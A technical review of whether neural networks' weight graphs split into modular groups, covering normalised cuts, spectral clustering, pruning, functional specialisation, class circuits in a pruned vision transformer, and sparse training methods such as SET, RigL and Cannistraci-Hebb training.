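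The second row shows why the formula divides by volume. If we only added up the edges between groups, the division with the smallest total would often separate one weakly connected neuron from the rest. The normalised cut discourages this because a group of one neuron contributes 1, the maximum for any group.

Scores are comparable only for the same number of groups. If connections were unrelated to the groups, about $1/k$ of the edge weight of each of $k$ equal groups would stay inside the group, and the score would be about $k - 1$. That is 1 for two groups and 11 for the 12 groups that Filan and colleagues used.

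### How spectral clustering finds a low value

There are seven ways to divide four neurons into two groups, but more than $10^{300}$ ways to divide a thousand. Spectral clustering replaces this search with an easier problem. It gives each neuron $i$ a number $y_i$ instead of a group label, and chooses the numbers to minimise

$$\frac{\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i\, y_i^2}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $d_i$ is the total edge weight attached to neuron $i$. The numbers $y_i$ must also satisfy $\sum_i d_i y_i = 0$, which rules out giving every neuron the same number. The ratio is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.

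If all the neurons in a group had to share one number, the minimum for two groups would equal the lowest possible normalised cut. Without that restriction, standard linear algebra gives the minimum, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian. The numbers come from the matching eigenvector.

In the four-neuron example, the solution is 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1 for neurons 1 to 4. Splitting them by sign gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the best division in the table. The minimum, which is the eigenvalue, is 0.2, slightly below this division's true value of 0.22. The eigenvalue can never be higher than the true value of the best division, so it is a lower limit for every division into two.

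To find more groups, the algorithm uses several eigenvectors, which give each neuron several coordinates, and puts neurons with similar coordinates together. This step usually starts from random positions, so two runs on the same network can return different groups, and neither result is guaranteed to be the best.

### Trained networks against their shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues published the two founding studies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) examined MLPs trained on small images. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) replaced it and added convolutional (filter-based) image networks, including large ones trained on ImageNet.

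The probability that a trained network has a lower cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies by chance is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Both studies also used networks with random starting weights as a baseline, to show what the architecture produces without training.

Trained networks were usually more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, considered the 2021 study's results for pruned networks the strongest. The MLPs were more clusterable than expected by chance, but the evidence for convolutional networks was mixed, and small ones did not reliably separate into groups.

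Filan and colleagues found that MLPs were much more modular when trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. The task is the same with or without dropout, so the groups cannot simply reflect the task's structure. They also found ways to make MLPs more clusterable during training with little loss of accuracy, so networks that perform about equally well can differ in how modular their wiring is.

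Filan and colleagues tested whether groups form because different parts of a network compute different things. They combined images into pairs and trained networks to classify both images in each pair, which gives a network two tasks it can compute separately. As a control, they used pairs made from the same thing twice.

The outcome depended on how the researchers arranged the images and measured clusterability. One of them explained in a comment on the Alignment Newsletter that when each image took up half of the input, networks trained on different images exceeded their shuffled copies in clusterability by more than the control networks did. Their normalised cuts were no lower than those of the control networks, though, so the margin was larger because their shuffled copies were harder to split. When the images were stacked instead, the networks trained on different images were somewhat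 more clusterable on both measures. This supports the idea that independent tasks encourage separate groups, but the effect is modest for an experiment designed to produce it.

### Does pruning create the groups?

Zach was less enthusiastic about the pruning result because he thought one could almost define pruning in terms of clusterability. This is plausible. In the four-neuron example, magnitude pruning first removes the weakest edge, which is the only one between the two groups, and the normalised cut drops from 0.22 to 0. If low clusterability mostly comes from many weak connections between groups, removing weak connections will raise it.

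In reply, the same researcher pointed to expander graphs, which have few edges but are hard to split, to show that a sparse graph does not have to be clusterable. The researcher conceded that expanders do not have the right shape to be neural networks, but added that the pruned networks were more clusterable than random networks with the same number of connections.

The concession was unnecessary. Prabhu, Varma and Namboodiri (2017), in *Deep Expander Networks*, had already built layered networks out of expanders. Each output neuron in a layer connects to only $D$ inputs, chosen at random, which is enough to produce an expander with high probability. For any set $S$ of inputs and any set $T$ of outputs in a layer with $n$ of each, the number of edges between them is approximately

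$$\frac{D\,|S|\,|T|}{n}$$

This is the number we would expect if the connections were independent of the two sets, so no choice of groups has many more edges inside the groups than expected by chance. The approximation is less accurate when $D$ is small.

Such networks can also perform well. A version of VGG-16 with expander layers and 1.65 million parameters reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for the original with 15 million. Prabhu and colleagues also compared expander layers with grouped convolutions, which divide the channels into blocks with no connections between them within the layer. With the same number of connections, the expander version of MobileNet, an image classifier, was over 4 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet at high sparsity. Imposing completely separate groups on a layer therefore reduced accuracy in this comparison, but the researchers fixed the groups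 before training, so a network might still benefit from groups it forms itself.

Zach's objection is still partly right, as the mathematics of expanders shows. When every neuron has $D$ edges of equal weight, the spectral gap of the graph is $1 - \lambda/D$, where $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records its connections. This gap equals the eigenvalue that spectral clustering computes, so no division into two groups can have a normalised cut below it. In a large graph, the gap can be at most about

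$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{D-1}}{D}$$

That is 0.75 for 64 edges per neuron, 0.52 for 16 and 0.13 for 4. Even for the best expander, the guarantee that a graph is hard to split weakens as the graph gets sparser.

The shuffle control accounts for the effect of sparsity alone, and it is a demanding test because randomly placed connections tend to form an expander. When pruned MLPs have lower normalised cuts than their shuffled copies, training and pruning together have produced more grouping than sparsity alone would. Pruning may still have exaggerated the grouping, since magnitude pruning would sharpen any loose groups that strong weights had already formed.

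Other pruned networks remain well connected. *Graph Expansion in Pruned Recurrent Neural Network Layers Preserve Performance* (2024) tested recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on spoken commands and on images presented as sequences. The pruned networks that met the conditions for expanders kept the accuracy of the unpruned ones. This is consistent with the findings of Filan and colleagues, since a network can have a large enough gap to count as an expander and still be easier to split than its shuffled copies.

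Some researchers have proposed good connectivity as an explanation for why sparse networks work. In *A Study on the Ramanujan Graph Property of Winning Lottery Tickets*, Pal, Biswas and colleagues (2022) examined whether tickets are Ramanujan graphs, which have a gap at least as large as the limit above. In *Sparse Neural Architectures and Deterministic Ramanujan Graphs*, Biswas, Kalra and colleagues built sparse networks from such graphs and report that they perform comparably to dense networks.

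But *Revisiting Pruning at Initialization Through the Lens of Ramanujan Graph* found no significant relationship between this property and how well different masks performed at the same sparsity, at least for masks chosen before training. Maximising the property could produce graphs that merely look random. A sparse network can evidently do well with either kind of wiring, so good accuracy after pruning is not evidence that its neurons form groups.

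### What the shuffled copies leave open

Shuffling also evens out the number of connections per neuron, so part of the difference in the normalised cut could come from a few very well-connected neurons rather than from groups.

Clusterability is also harder to interpret in larger networks. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that a bigger model offers more chances to find a good cut, so it is unclear what to compare it with. ResNet-50, a large ImageNet classifier, had one of the highest clusterability figures in the 2021 study, but the clustering algorithm was also less stable on it. Shah asked whether networks would still look modular if researchers searched for hundreds or thousands of groups. He also wondered whether a network trained on random labels would be less modular. Testing this would help separate the effect of the data from the effect of training itself.

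Even a stable clustering of one network would not show that a second training run produces the same groups. The normalised cut measures how well a network splits, not which neurons end up together, so two networks could have identical scores and completely different groups. To compare the groups, researchers would first have to match the two networks' neurons, as Adnan and colleagues did for lottery tickets.

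Some evidence of stability comes from networks whose designers imposed the division. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has two branches in its first two layers with no connections between them. Chelsea Voss and colleagues found that one branch tends to learn black-and-white edge filters and the other colour detectors. The same split appeared after retraining, even on a different set of photographs. Shah, who summarised this work in the same issue, found it plausible that ordinary networks contain a similar division without explicit branches, but the experiment did not test that. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues later studied whether groups found by clustering have specialised roles.

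### Recovering a structure known in advance

Nobody knows the correct way to divide image classification into parts, so there is nothing to check a network's groups against. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) avoided this problem by training MLPs on Boolean functions, which convert one string of zeros and ones into another. They built each function from simple logical operations, so they knew its structure. They looked for sub-functions that used separate inputs and sub-functions whose results several later parts reused.

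Their first test used dense networks on a task where two outputs depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and the other two only on inputs 3 and 4. For each input-output pair, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path and summed the products. If the wiring matched the task, these sums should have been much smaller when the output didn't depend on the input. They were in networks with one hidden layer, but with two or three hidden layers there was no significant difference at any of the three widths they tried.

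These networks all gave the right answers, so the irrelevant inputs must have had no net effect on their outputs. The path measure probably didn't detect this because, like the weight graph, it leaves out the signs of the weights.

Patil and colleagues then pruned the networks by magnitude in many rounds, retraining after each, until removing one more edge lowered accuracy, and this time the paths separated. But edge pruning failed on a function in which three intermediate units should feed everything that followed, because the pruned networks still used more than three. The researchers suspect that the early rounds removed some edges from every neuron, leaving none with enough connections to compute a sub-function that needs all the inputs.

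They solved this by pruning whole neurons first and edges afterwards. They ranked the neurons by estimating how much the loss would change if each neuron's activation were zero. The two procedures produced different wiring from the same kind of network on the same task, so a graph without a reused part may reflect the order of pruning.

To find groups in the pruned networks, Patil and colleagues did not use the normalised cut. They recorded which neurons in later layers each neuron can reach, and grouped neurons in the same layer that reach similar ones. They score a grouping with

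$$M = \sum_{i} \Big( A_{ii} - \big(\textstyle\sum_j A_{ij}\big)^2 \Big)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of all the pairwise differences that lies between group $i$ and group $j$. A negative value means that neurons in the same group are more alike than chance would make them.

In the network from the first section that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ and $|x_3 + x_4|$, pruning leaves hidden neurons 1 and 2 connected only to $y_1$, and hidden neurons 3 and 4 connected only to $y_2$. The correct grouping then scores −0.5, while grouping neuron 1 with 3 and neuron 2 with 4 scores 0. Before pruning, every hidden neuron has at least a small nonzero weight to both outputs, so this method cannot distinguish the four neurons. It therefore needs pruning to find the groups, whereas the normalised cut of the two halves is already about 0.02 before pruning because it accounts for the strength of the connections.

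Finally, the method joins groups in neighbouring layers if most of the edges leaving one and entering the other run between them. The required share was 90% for the Boolean functions and 60% for image tasks.

Patil and colleagues made 36 attempts on each of four functions, using three widths, three depths and four random starts. One of the functions had no separate parts at all, as a check against finding groups everywhere. The method usually succeeded when the network had more layers than the function had levels. It was less reliable in three other situations:

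- When two sub-functions shared more of their inputs, the method often merged the neurons between inputs and outputs into one group.
- When few later parts used a sub-function's result, the network often did not learn it as a separate part.
- When the network had fewer layers than a five-level function required, only the parts with separate inputs appeared, and the rest merged.

The last result counts as a failure partly because of how the designers chose to write the Boolean function, which can also be written with fewer levels and larger parts. The groups in a shallow network may accurately describe how that network computes the function even if they don't match the designers' version.

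The researchers also tried two tasks with handwritten digits. In the first, a network received two images together and had to classify both. In 33 of 36 attempts, the pruned network split into two completely separate parts. The separation was much clearer than Filan and colleagues found with paired images, but the pruning was also much more thorough, continuing for as long as the network could keep 99% accuracy.

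In the second task, the network had to recognise two digits from 0 to 7 and compute three logical functions of their binary forms. The method usually found the three output groups, and in deeper networks it also found the two groups that each processed one image. It usually put the neurons in the middle layers into a single group, even though the networks were about 98% accurate. Patil and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been too shallow for the task, or that these neurons were still recognising the digits.

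## Whether separate wiring means separate function

When the two-digit networks of Patil, Michael and Dovrolis split into disconnected halves, each half had to classify its own image because it received no information from the other. Most weight graphs divide much less cleanly, and their groups can still exchange plenty of information. Functional modularity is the degree to which different tasks or classes rely on different parts of the network. It depends on what the network does with its inputs, so a researcher cannot determine it from the weight graph alone.

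Filan and colleagues hoped that clusters would help engineers divide networks into meaningful pieces and so understand them. That hope depends on a chain of three claims:

1. The weight graph of a trained network splits into groups.
2. Each group does its own job.
3. The network's decisions are therefore simpler to explain, because only some of the groups matter for any one decision.

Comparisons with shuffled copies support the claim that the graph splits into groups of neurons, at least for MLPs. Whether each group has its own function is harder to test, partly because there is no agreed way to measure function. One can group neurons by the inputs they respond to or by their effect on the outputs. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, tried several methods of each kind. Methods based on inputs usually agreed with each other, as did methods based on outputs, but the two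 kinds agreed little with one another. The functional modules found in a network can therefore differ considerably depending on the measure used.

### Finding the weights that a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, grouped weights by function rather than by wiring. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one part of the task, at their trained values.

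They masked weights because clustering neurons can miss a functional division. Two tasks may use the same neuron through different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than carry signals for both.

In the first experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same input and output neurons for both operations and an extra input to specify which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, so the network had partly separated the two operations.

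In the second experiment, the network received four numbers and had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The masks for the two sums shared few weights, though one might expect the network to learn addition once and reuse it. In a feedforward network, removing the weights that the first sum needed reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second fell only to 94%. In a recurrent network, which could have done one sum after the other, accuracy fell to 2% on the first sum and stayed at 100% on the second.

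The network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the functions are similar. They suspect that networks have difficulty converting data from different places into a common form that one module could process.

Groups that are almost independent can therefore do the same job, as the two halves of the digit networks probably did. Someone who explained one group would have to examine the other from scratch to learn that it repeats the computation.

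The parts a network does separate may also not match the rules a person would use to describe the task. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then learned a mask on a set of commands that included "jump" alone but never with other words. The masked network did badly on the missing combinations, even though the commands in the set illustrated all the necessary rules. The full network had evidently used additional weights for particular combinations instead of applying one general rule.

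In image classifiers, each class seems to use some weights of its own on top of features that it shares with other classes. The researchers learned one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and other masks with one class left out. Leaving out a class removed weights that it needed, so its accuracy dropped sharply, while the other classes were hardly affected. But without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

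### How separate the groups have to be

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested how much separation it takes to produce specialisation. Their network had two fully connected recurrent modules of 100 neurons each, and they controlled its structural modularity by choosing what fraction $p$ of the possible connections between modules to include. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not.

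This task is easy to divide between the two modules because each can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other, namely whether the other digit is odd or even.

The researchers measured structural modularity with a score called $Q$, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance. For this network,

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

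$Q$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when nothing connects the modules. If we count every connection equally, the normalised cut from the previous section is $1 - 2Q$, which makes the results easier to compare with studies of trained networks.

They then measured specialisation in three ways. They tested how well a simple readout could identify each digit from a module's output, which they forced through a bottleneck of five neurons. They learned a mask for each digit and checked which module contained the surviving weights. Finally, they checked whether a module's activity stayed similar when only the other module's digit changed. They converted each result to a score between −1 and 1, where 1 means the module deals only with its own digit.

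| Possible connections present between modules | Connections in each direction | $Q$ | Normalised cut | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,800 | 0.35 | 0.31 | Little or none |
| 11% | 1,100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Mask score begins to rise substantially |
| 1% | 100 | 0.49 | 0.02 | The other two scores begin to rise |

On two of the three measures, the modules began to specialise only when about 99% of the possible connections between them were missing. The task requires sending only one bit, which takes far fewer than a hundred connections in each direction, and the modules apparently used the spare capacity to share information about the digits themselves.

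In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated the experiment with smaller modules and slightly different measures. Specialisation was still weak when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum $Q$. It also depended on conditions that the weight graph does not show. The modules specialised less when the two digits were usually the same, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. When both modules saw both digits, specialisation depended mainly on module size, and appeared when a module had too few neurons to recognise two digits by itself. The degree of specialisation also changed within a single network over the time steps it took to process an input.

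These experiments show that moderate structural modularity is not enough to make groups specialise. They are weaker evidence about groups that a network forms by itself, because Béna and Goodman fixed the two modules before training. In a network without fixed modules, neurons might have become separated during training because they had different functions. In the Boolean networks of the previous section, many of the groups found after pruning did match known sub-functions. Separate wiring can be evidence of separate function in such cases, but researchers have to establish how strong that evidence is for each kind of network.

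### Training networks to form groups

A more direct approach is to reward a network for forming groups during training. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) first applied spectral clustering to ordinary trained models and found that the clusters were highly enmeshed. This does not contradict Filan and colleagues, who compared networks with shuffled copies.

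Adding a loss term that discourages clusters from interacting produced models with smaller circuits, but the clusters were no more specialised in particular tasks than before. Smaller circuits make a model's decisions easier to explain, though here they do not seem to result from specialisation. One possible explanation is that each class still uses several clusters but needs fewer units within them.

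Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, also trained networks with a clustering penalty, as a baseline for their own method. They report that the penalty lowered accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles.

One method leaves the weights unconstrained and divides a layer of neurons into modules that compete for each image. Only the most strongly activated module passes on its output. The loss rewards choosing one module clearly for each image and using all the modules about equally often over many images. The competition does not use class labels, yet similar classes went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy on a set of 100 ImageNet classes stayed within roughly one percentage point of the ordinary network's.

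In another experiment, all modules stayed active during training. Different modules still responded to different classes, but they depended on each other and did not work well alone. Activity that looks specialised is therefore not enough to show that a module can do its job independently.

Separate function may even lead to separate wiring more naturally than the reverse. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks trained to reduce the information shared between two groups of neurons. The groups specialised in function first, and their connections separated later. Without this training objective, neurons responded to mixtures of signals, even in a memory task with two independent channels.

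### Communities in language models

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for groups of components in three related language models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They used pruning to estimate how much each component mattered for various sets of multiple-choice questions, and labelled each set with the cognitive skills it requires. They then linked components that mattered for similar skills and searched the resulting graph for communities.

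Each community of components had a distinctive mix of skills. But grouping the skills by the components they relied on did not reproduce standard categories such as memory, language or social cognition.

The researchers also trained only the community associated with a skill. This changed the weights more than training the same number of randomly chosen components, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the components worked best.

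The study is only indirect evidence about wiring, because the links in its graph represent shared importance for skills, not connections between components. Its training test is also a weak test of specialisation, because a component may be essential for a skill the model already has even if many other components could be trained to improve that skill. Still, the study provides no evidence that a language model contains separate parts for the skills that psychologists distinguish.

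### Class circuits in a pruned vision transformer

Zhang tested whether a more modular weight graph comes with simpler decisions in DeiT-III, a large vision transformer with 12 blocks that sorts ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned the model to 70% or 90% sparsity with Wanda, then trained the surviving weights for two more passes through the images. During this recovery training, some pruned models learned from the correct labels and others learned to imitate the dense model.

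Recovery training can change a model even without pruning. To measure this, Zhang gave the dense model the same extra training on labels without removing any weights. This finetuned dense control reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the original, 80.4% for the model at 70% sparsity and 61.5% for the one at 90%. Most of the drop in accuracy at 70% sparsity therefore came from the extra training.

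The control also changes how we should interpret pruning's effect on neuron specificity. Zhang scored neurons in the last block by how well their activations distinguished one class from the rest, where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The average at 70% sparsity was 0.791, slightly higher than the finetuned dense control's 0.773, though lower than the original model's 0.853. In DeiT-B, another vision transformer, pruning reduced specificity relative to the control.

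Pruning made the weight graph more modular than its sparsity alone would explain. Zhang divided each MLP block into 12 groups and measured how far its normalised cut lay below the average for shuffled copies. This modularity gap was 0.27 in both dense models and rose to 0.54 and 1.03 after pruning.

Much of the increase in modularity comes from where the zeros are. When Zhang left them in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap was about 0.33 at every sparsity level from 10% to 70%, and 0.48 at 90%. Wanda tends to remove weights from weakly active inputs, so some of the increase may reflect very well-connected units rather than groups. Even a gap of 1.03 is small compared with the score of 11 expected for 12 groups unrelated to the connections. By the standards of Béna and Goodman's experiment, the groups probably remain closely connected.

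Zhang searched for the circuit behind each of 100 classes to see whether decisions had become simpler. The model has 74,160 possible nodes, including attention heads, MLP neurons and the points where components read from or write to the residual stream. For each class, a learned mask kept the nodes needed to reproduce the model's own decision about whether an image belonged to that class, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages.

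A fair comparison of circuit sizes requires equal fidelity, because a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to make more mistakes. Simple agreement with the full model is a poor measure of fidelity. If a model recognises a class in only 10% of the images, a circuit that always answers "no" agrees with it 90% of the time. Zhang used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

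Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The circuit that always answers "no" has a kappa of zero. For each class, Zhang chose a kappa that the circuits of all the models could reach, and took the smallest circuit in each model that reached it.

The results for the original model and the pruned models that recovered with labels were as follows:

| | Dense | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
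|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit, share of nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Nodes found in at least 90% of the circuits | 2.66% | 2.90% | 3.11% |
| Average circuit, share of surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The modularity gap almost quadrupled, but in each of the four main pruned models, only 30 to 35 of the 100 classes had a smaller circuit than before pruning. Finetuning explains little of the increase in circuit size at 70% sparsity, where the circuits were still 0.58 percentage points larger than in the finetuned dense control.

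Pruning did not separate the circuits for different classes either. The core of nodes shared by nearly every class grew slightly. In the dense model, circuits for related classes, such as two kinds of bird, overlapped somewhat more than circuits for unrelated ones, and pruning left this difference almost unchanged.

The finding that pruned models have slightly larger circuits is less certain than the finding that their circuits are not smaller. Pruned models tolerate fewer missing nodes, and this alone may explain why they need larger circuits. When a random 10% of nodes were replaced by their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse model kept about half, and the 90% sparse model kept almost none. The measured size also depends on the search procedure. On 20 of the classes, the circuits of one 90% sparse model were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's when the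 training images were presented sorted by class, compared with 1.46 points when they were shuffled. Without a correction for LayerNorm rescaling, the pruned circuits looked slightly smaller than the dense ones, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Zhang also did not test whether each group does its own job. The study compared the circuits of different classes with each other, without checking which groups in the weight graph they passed through. A group might specialise in something that many classes need, such as detecting fur. In these models, however, more modular weights did not bring smaller or more separate circuits for individual classes.

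### Why counting weights gives the opposite impression

The first version of Zhang's paper, from March 2026, emphasised that circuits in the sparse model had about 2.5 times fewer edges than those in the dense one. The current version emphasises nodes instead.

The percentages in the table show that a circuit's weight count is misleading unless it is compared with the size of the model. The linear layers in the model's 12 blocks contain 84.9 million weights, of which the average dense circuit uses 22.8%, or about 19 million. At 70% sparsity, 25 million weights survive, and the average circuit uses 24.2% of them, or about 6 million. At 90%, it uses about 2 million. That is about a ninth of the dense circuit's weights, but only a tenth of the model's weights remain, so the circuit's share of the model is slightly larger.

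Wanda pruning would also remove roughly 90% of the weights from a randomly chosen set of nodes, so the lower weight count is not evidence that pruning isolated the computation for a class. Counting nodes avoids this problem because Wanda leaves most nodes available.

Fewer weights could still make a circuit easier to understand, since each neuron has fewer inputs to examine. Zhang looked for other signs of simplification, such as neurons with clearer roles, by comparing the 70% sparse model with the finetuned dense control, class by class. Changes in circuit size had no clear relation to changes in how specific the neurons were, or in how well heat maps identified the pixels that mattered for a decision.

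### Restoring the weights in a circuit

Zhang's weight-restoration test addresses the possible objection that the circuits themselves are meaningless. If the search returned more or less arbitrary sets of nodes, we could learn nothing about the effects of pruning from their sizes.

Zhang pruned the model to 70% sparsity without recovery training, which made it less confident in the correct classes. For each class, Zhang then took the circuit found in the dense model and restored the pruned weights between its nodes. These made up only 3.6% of the weights in the blocks on average, but restoring them reversed 93% of the fall in the log-probability of the correct class. Pruning had cut accuracy on the American alligator, the class with the largest drop, from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights brought it back to 92%.

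Restoring a similar number of weights in random nodes or in the circuits of other classes helped much less, undoing at most 42% of the damage. In a stricter comparison, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and by pruning score. Restoring the weights inside undid 94% of the damage, while restoring those outside undid 8%. Restoring weights chosen by their estimated importance for the class, without using a circuit, undid at most 65%.

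The circuits therefore contain weights that their classes depend on. This makes the size comparison harder to dismiss, although Zhang ran the restoration test only with circuits from the dense model. The result also shows that the dense model already had a degree of functional modularity, with overlapping circuits, even though its weight graph was only slightly easier to split than expected by chance. Pruning removed weights from these circuits regardless of which classes depended on them, and at 90% sparsity, classes with larger circuits tended to lose more accuracy.

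### Whether training can do what pruning does not

Wanda and magnitude pruning don't use information about which class a weight serves, so nothing in either method favours separating the classes. Zhang suggests that this is why the circuits did not become simpler. On this hypothesis, a network that is sparse or modular during training can organise its computation around that constraint, whereas pruning only removes weights after a dense network has organised its computation.

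The smaller circuits of Golechha and colleagues fit this idea, as do those that Gao and colleagues found in language models trained with sparse weights. However, these studies differ from Zhang's in their models and tasks, not only in the timing of the constraint. Zhang also cites a method that gets smaller circuits from language models after training by breaking their weight matrices into sparse factors. Unlike pruning, that method creates new units, so the choice of units may matter as well as the timing.

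The contrast between training and pruning is also less sharp than it sounds. Patil and colleagues' small networks did divide along task lines when the researchers alternated many rounds of pruning and retraining. Zhang's models had one round of pruning and two passes through the data, which may have been too little for them to reorganise. Zhang's experiments also covered only two vision transformers, both trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, and the margins of error reflect variation between classes but not between repeated training runs.

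Zhang proposes training the same architecture with sparse weights from the start. If the sparse model's class circuits were smaller at equal fidelity, that would favour the hypothesis. Adding a model that alternates pruning with long retraining would show whether the sparsity must be present from the start or the network just needs enough time to adapt to it.

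## Hubs, short paths and degree patterns in sparse wiring

Pruning can only keep connections that a dense network has already trained. Dynamic sparse training instead starts with few connections and keeps replacing some of them while the network learns. Researchers can describe the resulting wiring using network science, which studies graphs of systems such as power grids and brains.

### How a network grows its connections

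The simplest method is Sparse Evolutionary Training, or SET. Liu, Van der Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Insights into Sparse Neural Networks*, describe its steps:

1. Place a small number of connections at random between neighbouring layers.
2. Train the weights for one pass through the data.
3. Remove a fixed share of the connections, for example 20%, starting with the smallest absolute weights.
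4. Add the same number of new connections at random positions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

In step 1, each possible connection between layers of $n$ and $m$ neurons exists with probability

$$p = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon\,(n+m)}{nm},\ 1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the density. The expected number of connections is then $\epsilon(n+m)$, unless the layers are so small that $p$ reaches 1. With $\epsilon = 10$, two layers of 1,000 neurons have about 20,000 connections out of a possible million.

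Other methods mostly differ from SET in how they choose new connections. RigL, a method from 2019, adds the missing connections with the largest gradients. A missing connection is equivalent to a weight of zero, and its gradient shows how quickly the loss would change if that weight moved away from zero. RigL has to calculate gradients for connections that don't exist, so it loses some of the efficiency of sparse training.

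Cannistraci-Hebb training (CHT) looks only at the existing wiring when it adds connections. Suppose input neuron $u$ and output neuron $v$ of a layer have no connection. CHT looks for paths of three links between them, which run from $u$ to another output neuron, back to another input neuron, and then to $v$. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*, use the score

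$$S(u,v) = \sum_z \frac{1 + i_z}{1 + e_z}$$

The sum covers the neurons $z$ in the middle of these paths. $i_z$ is the number of links from $z$ to other such neurons, and $e_z$ is the number of its links to neurons outside this local group. A neuron with three internal links and no external ones adds 4 to the score, while one with three internal and seven external links adds only 0.5. New connections therefore tend to appear inside small, isolated groups. The method draws on the neuroscientist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons become connected when they are active together, since neurons in an isolated group should often be active together.

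The original CHT soon got stuck removing and regrowing the same connections. Zhang and colleagues' version, CHTs, chooses connections at random, weighted by score, so low-scoring ones can be chosen too.

### Sparse training against dense training

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with dense training on several tasks. A higher BLEU score means a translation more closely matches a human one, and a lower perplexity means a model predicts text better.

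| Network and measure | Connections kept | Dense | SET | RigL | CHTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 62.9% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 70.0% |
| Transformer, BLEU on Multi30k | 5% | 31.4 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| Transformer, BLEU on WMT17 | 5% | 25.2 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| LLaMA-60M, perplexity | 30% | 26.6 | 31.8 | 40.0 | 28.1 |
| LLaMA-1B, perplexity | 30% | 14.6 | 16.4 | 149.2 | 14.5 |

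MLPs are poorly suited to CIFAR-10, where the convolutional networks of earlier sections exceeded 90%, so the MLP result is less impressive than it looks. Removing connections may help mainly by preventing the MLP from memorising its training images. The language model results are more relevant to current systems. CHTs narrowly beat dense training in the 1-billion-parameter model but not in the smaller ones, and even the largest is small by current standards.

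RigL's perplexity was very poor because Zhang and colleagues trained the language models with low-precision numbers, which made the gradients too inaccurate to guide regrowth. RigL did much better at higher precision, but still worse than CHTs.

A variant called CHTss starts with half of the connections and gradually removes more. With 5% left at the end, it scored slightly above the dense network on Multi30k (32.0) but still below it on WMT17 (23.7). A period of denser training evidently helps, as it did for lottery tickets.

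The table doesn't isolate the effect of the regrowth rule, because CHTs also has its own starting wiring and its own way of removing connections. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*. They trained MLPs with three sparse layers, each with 1% of its possible connections, on four sets of small images. Half of the networks regrew connections at random and half used an earlier Cannistraci-Hebb rule, which chooses connections by topology. At least on these easy tasks, the Cannistraci-Hebb rule sped up learning but barely improved final accuracy, which was about the same on three datasets and slightly higher on the fourth.

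### What graph measures mean in a layered network

Network scientists developed most of their measures for graphs in which any two nodes can be connected. In an MLP, only neurons in neighbouring layers can be connected, which distorts some of these measures.

The degree of a node is its number of connections, and a hub is a node with an unusually high degree. In a layered network, it helps to count incoming and outgoing connections separately, because a neuron with many incoming connections combines many inputs, while one with many outgoing connections sends its output to much of the next layer.

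Layer sizes can create hubs by themselves. In Sulyok and colleagues' networks, a neuron in the last hidden layer has about 10 incoming connections, but the output layer is dense, so each of its 10 neurons has 1,000. If all the neurons were pooled, those ten would appear as hubs even though training did not create them.

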